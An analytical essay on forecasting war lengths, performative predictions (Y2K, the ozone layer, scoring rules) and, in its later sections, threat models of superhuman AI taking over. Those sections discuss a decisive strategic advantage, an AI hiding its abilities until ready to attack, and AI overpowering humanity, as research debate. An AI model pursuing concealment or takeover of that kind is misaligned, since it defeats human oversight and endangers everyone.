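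Slantchev (2004), in *How Initiators End Their Wars*, used data on 104 wars to test theories that predict that greater uncertainty makes wars longer, and that what governments learn during a war matters more than what they knew beforehand. If these theories are right, even a well-informed forecaster lacks much of the relevant evidence on the first day of a war. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that if states fight because of things they can't know about each other, researchers will have trouble predicting which crises become wars. The same reasoning should apply to how wars end, because governments that could foresee the final terms could agree on them immediately and avoid the fighting.

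Governments that agree about who is winning may still keep fighting if neither trusts the other to keep a deal. A state that expects to grow weaker, for example, may fear that its rival will demand more later. By late 1944 most observers could see that Germany would lose the Second World War. The Allies still insisted on unconditional surrender, partly because Hitler had broken so many agreements, and Germany fought on until May 1945.

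A history of conflict can also make a settlement harder. Long argues in *Time Present and Time Past* that past wars between two states make their publics more eager for military victory and leave leaders with fewer compromises they could accept without losing support at home.

### Short wars that became long

In August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II reportedly told German troops that they would be home before the leaves fell from the trees. The First World War lasted more than four years. Stig Förster and Holger Herwig doubt that German planners shared the "short-war illusion" that historians used to attribute to Europe's leaders. Helmuth von Moltke, the former head of the general staff, had warned parliament in 1890 that the next war might last seven years, or even thirty. His nephew, who held the post in 1914, had told the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle.

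Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks does not prove that its generals expected a short war, although it is often taken as proof. Generals who feared losing a long war would have had good reason to gamble on a short one. Some people outside Germany also expected a long war. Lord Kitchener, Britain's war minister, told the cabinet in August 1914 to prepare for at least three years.

Leaders on both sides went to war thinking they could win. At least one side in such a war has to be wrong, so governments can be poor at forecasting victory even when they forecast a war's length reasonably well.

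Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, made a much better forecast. According to Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, Yamamoto said in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year in a war against the United States, but had no confidence in the second and third years. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and conquered much of South-East Asia. Almost exactly six months after the attack, it lost four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway, and within about a year it was on the defensive.

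Yamamoto had lived in the United States and knew how much its factories could produce. Two months before the conversation, Congress had authorised a huge expansion of the navy, including 18 aircraft carriers, so he could reason from a published schedule. But the first of the new large carriers did not join the fleet until the end of 1942. The Americans won at Midway with older ships, helped by some luck and by having broken Japanese codes. Yamamoto's reasoning is a better explanation of why Japan could not recover than of why the turning point came after six months.

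People also remember his warning because it came true. Japan's war minister, Hajime Sugiyama, had told the emperor in 1937 that the war in China would be over in about a month, but it lasted eight years.

### What counted as the end in Iraq

In February 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that a war with Iraq "could last six days, six weeks. I doubt six months." On 28 March, eight days after the invasion began, the columnist Bay (2003) drew on war games to guess that major operations would take five to six weeks. How well these forecasts did depends on the event chosen as the end of the war:

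| Possible end of the war | Time since the invasion |
|---|---|
| Baghdad falls, 9 April 2003 | 3 weeks |
| President Bush announces the end of major combat, 1 May 2003 | 6 weeks |
| The last US combat forces leave, December 2011 | 8 years and 9 months |

Bay had forecast the length of major operations, and he was right about them. Rumsfeld's forecast was right for the war against Saddam Hussein's army but badly wrong for the whole conflict, if that was what he meant.

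Bennett and Stam also applied their model to Iraq. Strategy is one of the model's inputs, and Iraqi resistance soon changed from conventional defence to guerrilla attacks, so any forecast from the model depends on which part of the war it covers. Forecasters who use past cases have the same difficulty. The median war between states lasts 139 days, but by 2004 guerrilla wars were the better comparison. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2019) describes an estimate based on 28 conflicts since 1945 in which a developed country fought guerrillas in a developing one. All of them had lasted more than a year.

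The likely winner also depended on the aim. Sullivan's model gave the United States a 70% chance of changing the regime in Iraq, which it did within weeks. The model gave the later aim of supporting a weak new government a 26% chance of success.

### Kyiv and Kabul

In early February 2022, Fox News reported that General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February, failed to take the city and withdrew from the area by early April. The war was still going on more than three years later, though *Predictions of War Duration* notes that Russia's leaders and many commentators had expected it to last no more than two weeks.

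These forecasters were wrong about both the outcome and the length of the war. They overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Ukraine's will to fight, so they expected Russia to win easily and therefore quickly.

Six months earlier, American officials had correctly seen that the Taliban might take Kabul but expected the Afghan army to hold out much longer than it did. On 11 August 2021, news reports quoted an intelligence assessment that the city could fall within 90 days, and the Taliban took it four days later.

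### Forecasts of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Denaro (2026), in *Wait, I Thought We Won the War Already?*, recalls that President Trump told the New York Times he intended the strikes to continue for "four to five weeks". The Franklin News-Post published photographs of Iranians after the announcement of a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. If the ceasefire counts as the end of the war, the war lasted four days longer than the five weeks Trump had given. But the fighting resumed, and in early December Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) was still describing a nine-month war and an American blockade of Iran's ports.

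Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports the same problem among bettors, who disagreed about whether the two countries' June announcement of an agreement counted as a peace deal. A question about Ukraine in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) avoids this by specifying a written ceasefire signed by authorised representatives of both governments by a certain date.

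One forecast of the Iran war's length can be partly scored. On 13 May, 74 days into the war, freerangestats.info used only the lengths of past wars to estimate a median total of 261 days, with an 80% range from 95 to 1,752. It counted the blockade as part of the war. The war passed the median on 16 November without ending, so the forecast's 50% chance that it would be over by then gets a Brier score of 0.25. The method used no information about Iran but did much better than a confident forecast of a few weeks.

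The same data show how the forecast should change as the war continues. In May, the war had a 50% chance of lasting more than 261 days and a 20% chance of lasting more than 1,141 days, which would take it into April 2029. Now that it has lasted more than 261 days, the chance that it will last more than 1,141 is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

AI systems also expected a short war at first. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several language models the news available at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. As the war spread, the models' predictions moved from a fairly quick settlement towards a drawn-out stalemate. Li and colleagues also asked 42 questions with checkable answers, about topics such as attacks on shipping. They waited at least a week before marking an event as not having occurred, but they warn that some of these events could still happen later.

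Some later forecasts can't be judged yet. In September, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta told The Guardian that the war would probably continue unresolved for another six months, according to IANS's *Iran war may last six months* (2026). He will have been wrong if it is resolved before March 2027. *Iran War Day 238* (Day, 2026) reports that a UN ambassador said the war "could" last another year, which will be hard to prove wrong whatever happens.

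### When length decides the winner

A forecast of who will win a war often depends on an unstated forecast of how long the war will last. Suppose a strong country has a 20% chance each year of defeating a guerrilla movement. The guerrillas can't defeat the country in battle, but they win if it gives up and leaves. If the country's voters will support the war for three years, the country has a 49% chance of winning. If they will support it for ten, the chance is 89%. A forecaster therefore can't tell which side is the favourite from knowledge of the two armies alone, without knowing how long the voters will support the war.

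The United States lost in Vietnam even though it won most of the large battles. Support at home fell as the war dragged on, and the United States withdrew its troops in 1973. North Vietnam captured the South two years later. In the First World War, by contrast, a naval blockade helped wear Germany down by leaving its people short of food, and the shortages mattered more the longer the war lasted.

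A long war also gives other countries time to join. Germany had forced Russia out of the First World War by March 1918, but the United States had joined the year before, and its troops were arriving in France in large numbers by that summer. In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that North Korean resistance would end by Thanksgiving and that China was unlikely to intervene. Chinese troops entered Korea within days and drove his forces back, and the war ended in 1953 with neither side in control of the whole country.

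The side that starts a war tends to do worse in long ones. Isakov (2024) estimates from Correlates of War data that its chance of losing is 33% in the first half-year and rises to 50% by the middle of the third year. The simple two-sided contest, in which length is unrelated to who wins, is therefore a poor guide to real wars. Delay may not itself cause defeat, since wars against tougher opponents are likely to be both longer and harder to win.

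Ya Libnan's *Iran war, said to be over “very soon,” nears 6 months* (August 2026) reported that Washington and Tehran were each betting that they could outlast the other. Azizi's *How the War in Iran Could Escalate* (October 2026) argued that Tehran was unlikely to let Washington end the war quickly. On 1 December, Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade. The United States has by far the stronger military, but whether it gets the outcome it wants depends partly on how long each government can withstand lost oil exports, high fuel prices and ships kept at sea for months.

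## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

A government that believes a forecast of a long war may make peace early, which would make the forecast wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reactions like this made reliable economic forecasts impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it was about (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

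The sociologist Robert Merton described how such reactions can make a forecast false or true. In 1936 he gave the example of Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. The prediction encouraged workers to organise into unions, which helped to slow or prevent what Marx had predicted. This was a self-defeating forecast, one that leads people to prevent what it predicts.

A self-fulfilling forecast starts out false and leads people to make it true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails, although it would otherwise have survived. Merton called this "a reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof that it was true.

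### Can a public forecast be correct?

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied election polls. They showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

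For a single probability, a graph can prove this. The horizontal axis shows the published risk and the vertical axis shows the actual risk, both from 0% to 100%. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A second line shows what the actual risk would be after people respond to each published risk. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

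Suppose a health agency publishes the risk p of a serious epidemic, and people take more precautions the higher it is, so that the actual risk is 0.8 − 0.7p. The correct forecast solves p = 0.8 − 0.7p, which gives p = 0.8/1.7, or 47%. But if people act only when p exceeds 50%, and their precautions cut the risk from 80% to 10%, no number is correct:

| Published risk | Actual risk if people respond gradually | Actual risk if people act only above 50% |
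|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 47% | 47% | 80% |
| 50% | 45% | 80% |
| 51% | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 24% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If people respond gradually, the agency can find the 47% by repeatedly publishing the risk that followed its last forecast. Starting at 80%, it would publish 24%, then 63%, 36% and 55%, getting closer each time. If people act only when the forecast is above 50%, the agency would alternate between 80% and 10% forever.

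Companies do something similar when they retrain a machine-learning model on data that its predictions have affected. Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the epidemic example, trial and error works because each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by less than a point.

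*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who can randomise can always make forecasts that are right on average, even when responses to the forecast are abrupt. The agency could publish 50% on 58 occasions out of 100 and 51% on the other 42, and an epidemic would follow about half the time, as forecast. But Perdomo points out that forecasts can match outcomes and still be undesirable. In this case, publishing 51% every time would have cut the risk to 10%.

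The 1954 proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing how far people will believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If half the public ignores the agency, the actual risk is 0.8 − 0.35p and the correct forecast is 59%. Publishing 47% would leave the risk at 64%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when traders face uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

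There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose Merton's bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published risk is below 50%, and a 98% chance if it is 50% or higher. Forecasts of 2% and 98% are then both correct and have the same expected Brier score, but publishing the 98% forecast makes the bank much more likely to fail.

### Two prevention paradoxes

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" in 1981 for measures that greatly help a population but offer little to each person in it. Suppose a seat-belt law halves the yearly chance of dying in a crash from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a country of 50 million, the law saves 5,000 lives a year, but each person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among those saved.

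People now often use "prevention paradox" to mean that successful prevention makes the warning look false, whereas Rose's paradox is about who benefits from a measure and needs no forecast. The virologist Christian Drosten used the term in the newer sense in April 2020, when Germans who saw that their hospitals were not overwhelmed asked why their shops had to close. This kind of paradox is a problem for anyone scoring forecasts, because a forecaster who was simply wrong can use it as an excuse.

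### The year 2000 computer bug

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s governments and consultants warned that payrolls, telephones and power supplies could fail, and some people expected civilisation to collapse. Organisations checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. The United States spent about $100 billion, and estimates of worldwide spending ranged from $200 billion to $500 billion.

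Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists late Medicare payments, double charges on credit cards and trouble with a spy satellite system, but no serious disruption. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) quotes John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, as saying that without the repairs, telecommunications and financial systems "would simply have not functioned".

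Sceptics point to countries that spent little and had little trouble. According to Nextgov (2000), members of Congress had named China, Russia and Italy as likely to suffer most. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, adds that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and that a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

This argument is stronger because sceptics made it in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that about 35% of failures would come during 1999, as computers began handling dates that fell in 2000. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that when no serious failures came that year, sceptics predicted that even countries that had done little to prepare would be fine.

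Defenders of the spending replied that these countries relied less on computers and had made more repairs than outsiders realised. The Senate committee thought that many had caught up in the last two months of 1999 by using tools and lessons from countries that started earlier. Some set their clocks back. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that large companies in Italy and Spain had not ignored the problem, even if their governments did less in public. These replies are plausible, but most came after the forecasts had failed. They also fit some cases less well than others. Down To Earth mentions South Korea as another country that did little, although it had plenty of computers.

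Another defence of the Y2K repairs is that private companies would not have wasted so much money. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes the congressman Stephen Horn as saying that boards of directors would not have allowed such waste. But companies had a reason to overspend, because a manager whose computers failed would have been in far more trouble than one who paid for unnecessary repairs.

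Tests run before the date are better evidence than either argument. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the end of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The bug was real, since more than 70% of surveyed companies had problems with it before 2000. They fixed nearly all of these without the public noticing, which supports Quiggin's view that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

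The experience of countries that spent little on repairs is strong evidence against the forecast that a country needed anything like the American effort to avoid disaster. We can't infer from it what would have happened with no repairs anywhere, because those countries benefited from other countries' work. Repairs to the main systems of banks and telephone companies were probably necessary, but much of the other spending probably achieved little.

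### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

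The next year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Nobody had forecast this ozone hole, because the models left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. The warning was right about chlorine but did not include where or how the worst damage would happen.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. The amount of chlorine in the upper atmosphere has been falling since about 2000. A 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

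There is only one ozone layer, so nobody can compare countries that acted with countries that didn't. The evidence about what would have happened without action comes from chemistry. In 1987, measurements from a research aircraft inside the Antarctic ozone hole showed that ozone dropped sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065.

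Those figures depend on the assumed 3% growth, and companies might have switched to other gases anyway. But scientists had measured the main chemical reactions directly, so the evidence that action prevented serious damage is much stronger for ozone than for the computer bug.

### How to score a forecast that people act on

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by saying what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and there will be many cases only if they don't impose it. No single forecast is correct, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the officials do. The AI Futures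 Project's dates are also conditional, since they assume no deliberate slowdown.

People can check a conditional forecast only for the action they actually took. If officials always act, a forecaster can exaggerate the danger of doing nothing and never be caught. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that decision makers can get accurate conditional forecasts if they choose at random, with some chance of taking each action. No government would decide at random whether to protect the ozone layer, but a company in 1998 could have picked a few unrepaired machines at random, disconnected them and set their clocks forward to 2000 to see whether they failed.

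When nobody has randomised, the next best test is to compare places that acted with places that did not, and to choose them before the outcome is known. Suppose an onlooker thinks a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, the chance of disaster is 80% with no preparation, 40% with some and 10% with thorough preparation. If it is wrong, the chance is 5% regardless:

| What happens | Chance of this if the warning is right | Chance of this if it is wrong | Onlooker's new probability that it is right |
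|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster in a place that prepared thoroughly | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| No disaster in a place that prepared somewhat | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| No disaster in any of three such places | 22% | 86% | 20% |
| No disaster in a place that did not prepare | 20% | 95% | 17% |

The first row shows why forecasters should get no automatic credit when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. If everyone prepared thoroughly, its absence is almost no evidence either way. The third row resembles the case of China, Russia and Italy, but it assumes that the three outcomes are independent. If the same repair tools saved all three countries, the three outcomes provide little more evidence than one would.

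The Brier score can also reward a slightly wrong forecast when the forecast influences the outcome. In the epidemic example with a gradual response, the agency would get its best expected score by publishing 48%, although the correct figure is 47%. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't reliably reward correct forecasts in such cases. A prediction market may do better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that if each trader has a small share of the market, the market's forecast ends up close to a self-consistent one.

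### Does reaction change the date more than the outcome?

In financial markets, a forecast that people believe can more easily change when an event happens than whether it happens. If traders believed a forecast that shares would crash on 1 March, they would sell before then, and the crash would come early. A forecast that shares will crash at some point can be widely believed and still come true.

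Engineers delayed a shortage of internet addresses after forecasting it, but they didn't prevent it. Around 1990 they forecast that a popular size of address block would run out by about 1994. They responded by handing out addresses in more flexible amounts, and later by letting many devices share one address. The central pool of addresses ran out in February 2011.

The date of the year 2000 bug was fixed, so repairs could change only whether computers failed on that date. In Merton's example, the rumour also changed whether the bank failed, because the bank was sound. If the bank had been insolvent, the rumour would only have made it fail sooner.

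A slightly stronger reaction can prevent an event that a weaker one would only delay. In the earlier lake example, raising the dam slightly more slowly than the water rose only delayed the spill, while raising it slightly faster made a spill unlikely. Weak reactions are usually cheaper and easier to agree on than strong ones, so warnings may delay events more often than they prevent them. This could be true of political reactions to warnings about AI.

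## Whether an eventual advantage for superhuman AI settles the contest

A warning could still change the outcome even if it only delayed superhuman AI, because people could use the extra time to build defences. Even if an AI far more capable than humanity would beat people as surely as Stockfish beats them at chess, people might have adequate defences before anyone builds such an AI.

### What the claim includes

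In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough for its holder to take over the whole world. People who expect AI to gain one eventually may be claiming up to three things:

- An AI far more capable than humanity would win a conflict with it.
- Someone will build such an AI.
- Someone will build it before people have adequate safeguards.

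Humanity loses in this way only if all three claims are true and the AI's goals conflict with human ones. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that such an AI would win, 80% sure that someone will build it, and 64% sure that, if it is built, it will come before the safeguards. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.64, or about 49%. A forecaster can therefore be nearly certain that the AI would win a conflict and still think humanity has at least an even chance of avoiding this defeat.

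If "far more capable" covers everything useful in a conflict, including weapons, manufacturing and persuasion, the claim that a far more capable AI would win is almost true by definition. But that definition makes it harder to show that anyone will build such an AI, because a system could be far better than people at mathematics and programming and still not meet it.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI that could defeat the world of 2026 might lose to a later world whose armies and computer networks used AI. Bostrom's definition also requires control, which some warnings do not, since an AI could destroy civilisation and itself without ever controlling anything.

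### A race between two dates

Safeguards here are anything that would keep people in control once a superhuman AI exists, such as a reliable way to contain it or give it harmless goals. Suppose the AI and the safeguards are both certain to arrive eventually, the AI in 8 years on average and the safeguards in 10, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. If the two dates are independent and follow bell curves, the AI's lead also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 years. The probability that this lead is positive, meaning the AI arrives first, is 64%.

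If governments delay the AI by three years without slowing work on safeguards, the AI arrives one year after the safeguards on average, and its chance of coming first falls to 43%. The safeguards are now more likely to come first, even though both events are still certain to happen. Knowing only that both will happen eventually is therefore not enough to tell which is more likely to happen first.

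The result also depends on how the two dates are related and on whether adequate safeguards are possible:

| Assumption | Chance that the AI comes first | The same, if the AI is delayed by 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent dates, as above | 64% | 43% |
| Both dates twice as uncertain | 57% | 46% |
| Closely linked dates (a correlation of 0.9) | 87% | 29% |
| Independent dates, but a 30% chance that no safeguard would ever be adequate | 75% | 60% |

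The arrival dates of superhuman AI and its safeguards might be closely linked if the same research led to both. A forecaster would then be no better at predicting either date, but could predict their order with much more confidence, because a surprise that brought one forward would usually bring the other forward too. People who can't predict when superhuman AI will arrive may therefore still have good reasons to believe that safeguards will or won't be ready. Those reasons have to be about the gap between the two dates, so knowing that the AI will arrive eventually isn't enough.

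### When the dates stop mattering

If no safeguard would ever be adequate, the AI wins the race no matter when it arrives. Delaying it gives people more years of safety but does not change the outcome unless the delay is permanent. In the last row of the table, a 30% chance that no safeguard would ever be adequate cuts the benefit of a three-year delay from 21 percentage points to 15.

Dates may also stop mattering if AI becomes dangerous so suddenly that nobody can respond. This applies only to defences that people can't build until they have seen the danger. If they can finish the defences beforehand, a sudden jump in capability does no harm, and it still matters whether the defences or the dangerous AI comes first.

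Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how much people can do beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals they intend, right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can learn from earlier failures, such as small-scale examples of AI pursuing the wrong goals, which they can already study. If he is wrong, and developers can learn which safeguards work only from a dangerous AI, the safeguards will come too late.

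The order could also favour humanity. If companies found AI useless until they could control it reliably, they would have to develop the safeguards before putting it to work. Christiano doubts this because he expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment.

### The case for acting without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares think the date can't be known. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that people must be able to "act from a position of uncertainty, or we won't act at all". They also see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to act.

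The race above supports their point about waiting. The AI has a 23% chance of arriving within five years, so a government that waited that long for a better forecast would have a 23% chance of waiting too long. It could reasonably decide this was too risky without knowing whether the AI was most likely to arrive in year 6 or year 12.

But the 23% comes from a rough forecast of the date. If the forecast were instead 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance within five years would be about 1%, and waiting for better evidence would be much more reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to name a year, but anyone who says that governments must act now is assuming that the chance of an early arrival is not tiny. The AI Futures Project forecasts a good chance that AI will be able to replace an AI company's programmers by 2030 if nobody slows down. That forecast supports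 the assumption better than the Stockfish comparison does.

### Will there be time to respond?

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about how the contest would end. He thinks that if incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were running somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. They disagree mostly about what happens before then.

Yudkowsky has described an AI that invents microscopic machines and uses them to overpower everyone. Christiano thinks that by the time any AI can do this, slightly weaker ones will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research, including research on safeguards. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that training would weed out those that held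 back.

In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, a slow takeoff means that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that people would then see something enormous happening before it became catastrophic, and would have time to prepare. Yudkowsky replies that economic growth could stay ordinary until the end, because having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism doesn't produce anywhere near 95% of its effects.

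Even on Christiano's view, there may not be much time. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and he expects the world to become unrecognisable years, or possibly only months, after AI starts to have a large impact. By comparison, the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. People might also not use the time well. In 2019 Christiano thought humanity was as likely as not to meet such a challenge, and the response to Covid made him less confident.

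He predicted that AI able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. That prediction is becoming testable because, by METR's estimate, Anthropic was close to that point in October 2026. If alignment research has sped up as much, that supports his view that safeguards can keep pace. If it hasn't, companies may be using AI mainly to make more capable AI, and the average gap in the race may be growing.

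### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish new AI methods, which can improve quickly, from applications and their adoption. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

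Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, using methods such as audits, limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs. An organisation would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. And because people will have AI tools too, they think the right comparison is between an AI and humans *with* AI.

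AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Part of the dispute is about whether an AI can gain power only if people give it power. For example, a hospital that refuses to buy an AI can still be hacked by one.

Slow adoption can delay safeguards too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that power grids and water systems may run software with known flaws for years or even decades, because their owners can't easily interrupt service to repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. But slow adoption leaves those systems exposed if attackers can use a new AI immediately and defenders need ten years to install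 its repairs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also leaves out military AI, because of its secrecy and different dynamics. This is a large omission if the argument is used to rule out a decisive advantage, since armies are one of the most direct routes to one. They describe the outcome they consider most typical and give no probabilities, so their view allows for a substantial chance that things go much faster.

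They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A large and lasting AI lead in either would suggest that human abilities are further from the limit than they think. Studies in which people lose nothing by letting AI change their opinions would not fairly test the prediction about persuasion.

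### Rivals a few months apart

To dominate the world, an AI would have to overcome other AI systems as well as people. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on its index of AI capabilities. In the summer, the best Chinese models were about four months behind the American leaders on the same index, though it may understate the gap. These comparisons cover public models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones.

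With leads this small, no developer's AI is close to dominating the others, but a small lead could grow quickly. Suppose AI speeds up the leader's research tenfold, and its rival gets the same speedup four months later. In those four months, the leader makes progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. Whether this gives it a decisive advantage depends on how much 40 months of progress is worth and whether the rival can steal or copy the results.

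Close competition also leaves little time for caution. A developer with a four-month lead can pause for only four months before its rival catches up. In the race between AI and safeguards, that delay lowers the AI's chance of coming first only from 64% to 62%. A three-year delay would require all the leading developers to slow down, including those in other countries.

Some people hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. Suppose there are three equally capable systems, each with a 50% chance of being reliably on humanity's side, and one such system is enough to stop the others. If each system's reliability is independent of the others', the chance that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But if all three developers use the same training method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is only 50%. Evidence that different companies' models have the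 same faults would therefore weaken the case for relying on competition.

### Acting before a rival gets ahead

A government that expects a rival to gain a lasting advantage may attack while it still can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why the two sides may be unable to avoid war even if they agree about the facts. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise.

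Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war against its rival now and will have an 80% chance later. War destroys 20% of what the two states are competing for. The rival can expect 56% of the original total (0.7 × 0.8) if it fights now. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 64% from a war (0.8 × 0.8) and will demand at least that much, leaving the rival with at most 36%. The rival therefore does better by fighting now. Both would do better than in a war now if the rising state could guarantee its rival 60% forever without one, because the rising state would keep 40% instead of the 24% it can expect from fighting. But no court or police force could make it keep that promise.

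In general, if both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers to fight when

Δ > d / (1 − d),

where Δ is the expected rise in the other state's chance of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. With d at 20%, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. With d at 50% or more, no rise is large enough, which is one reason nuclear powers rarely fight each other directly. But with d at 5%, a rise of just over 5 points is enough. If a government can sabotage a rival's AI project cheaply and without starting a wider war, it may therefore be tempted to do so over quite a small change in the balance of power.

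Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to behave in roughly this way. They argue that any state trying to gain total dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by spying and tampering, then by open cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing its data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Moving data centres deep underground would not easily prevent sabotage, because they could take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get in.

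They give two precedents from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. The precedents show that fear of a shift in power can make people consider extreme measures, but they are poor evidence that governments will carry out such measures.

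*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage are likely to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently. That delay might be enough for safeguards to be ready first. But if safety researchers use the same computers as everyone else, sabotage could delay safeguards by just as long. The paper also warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

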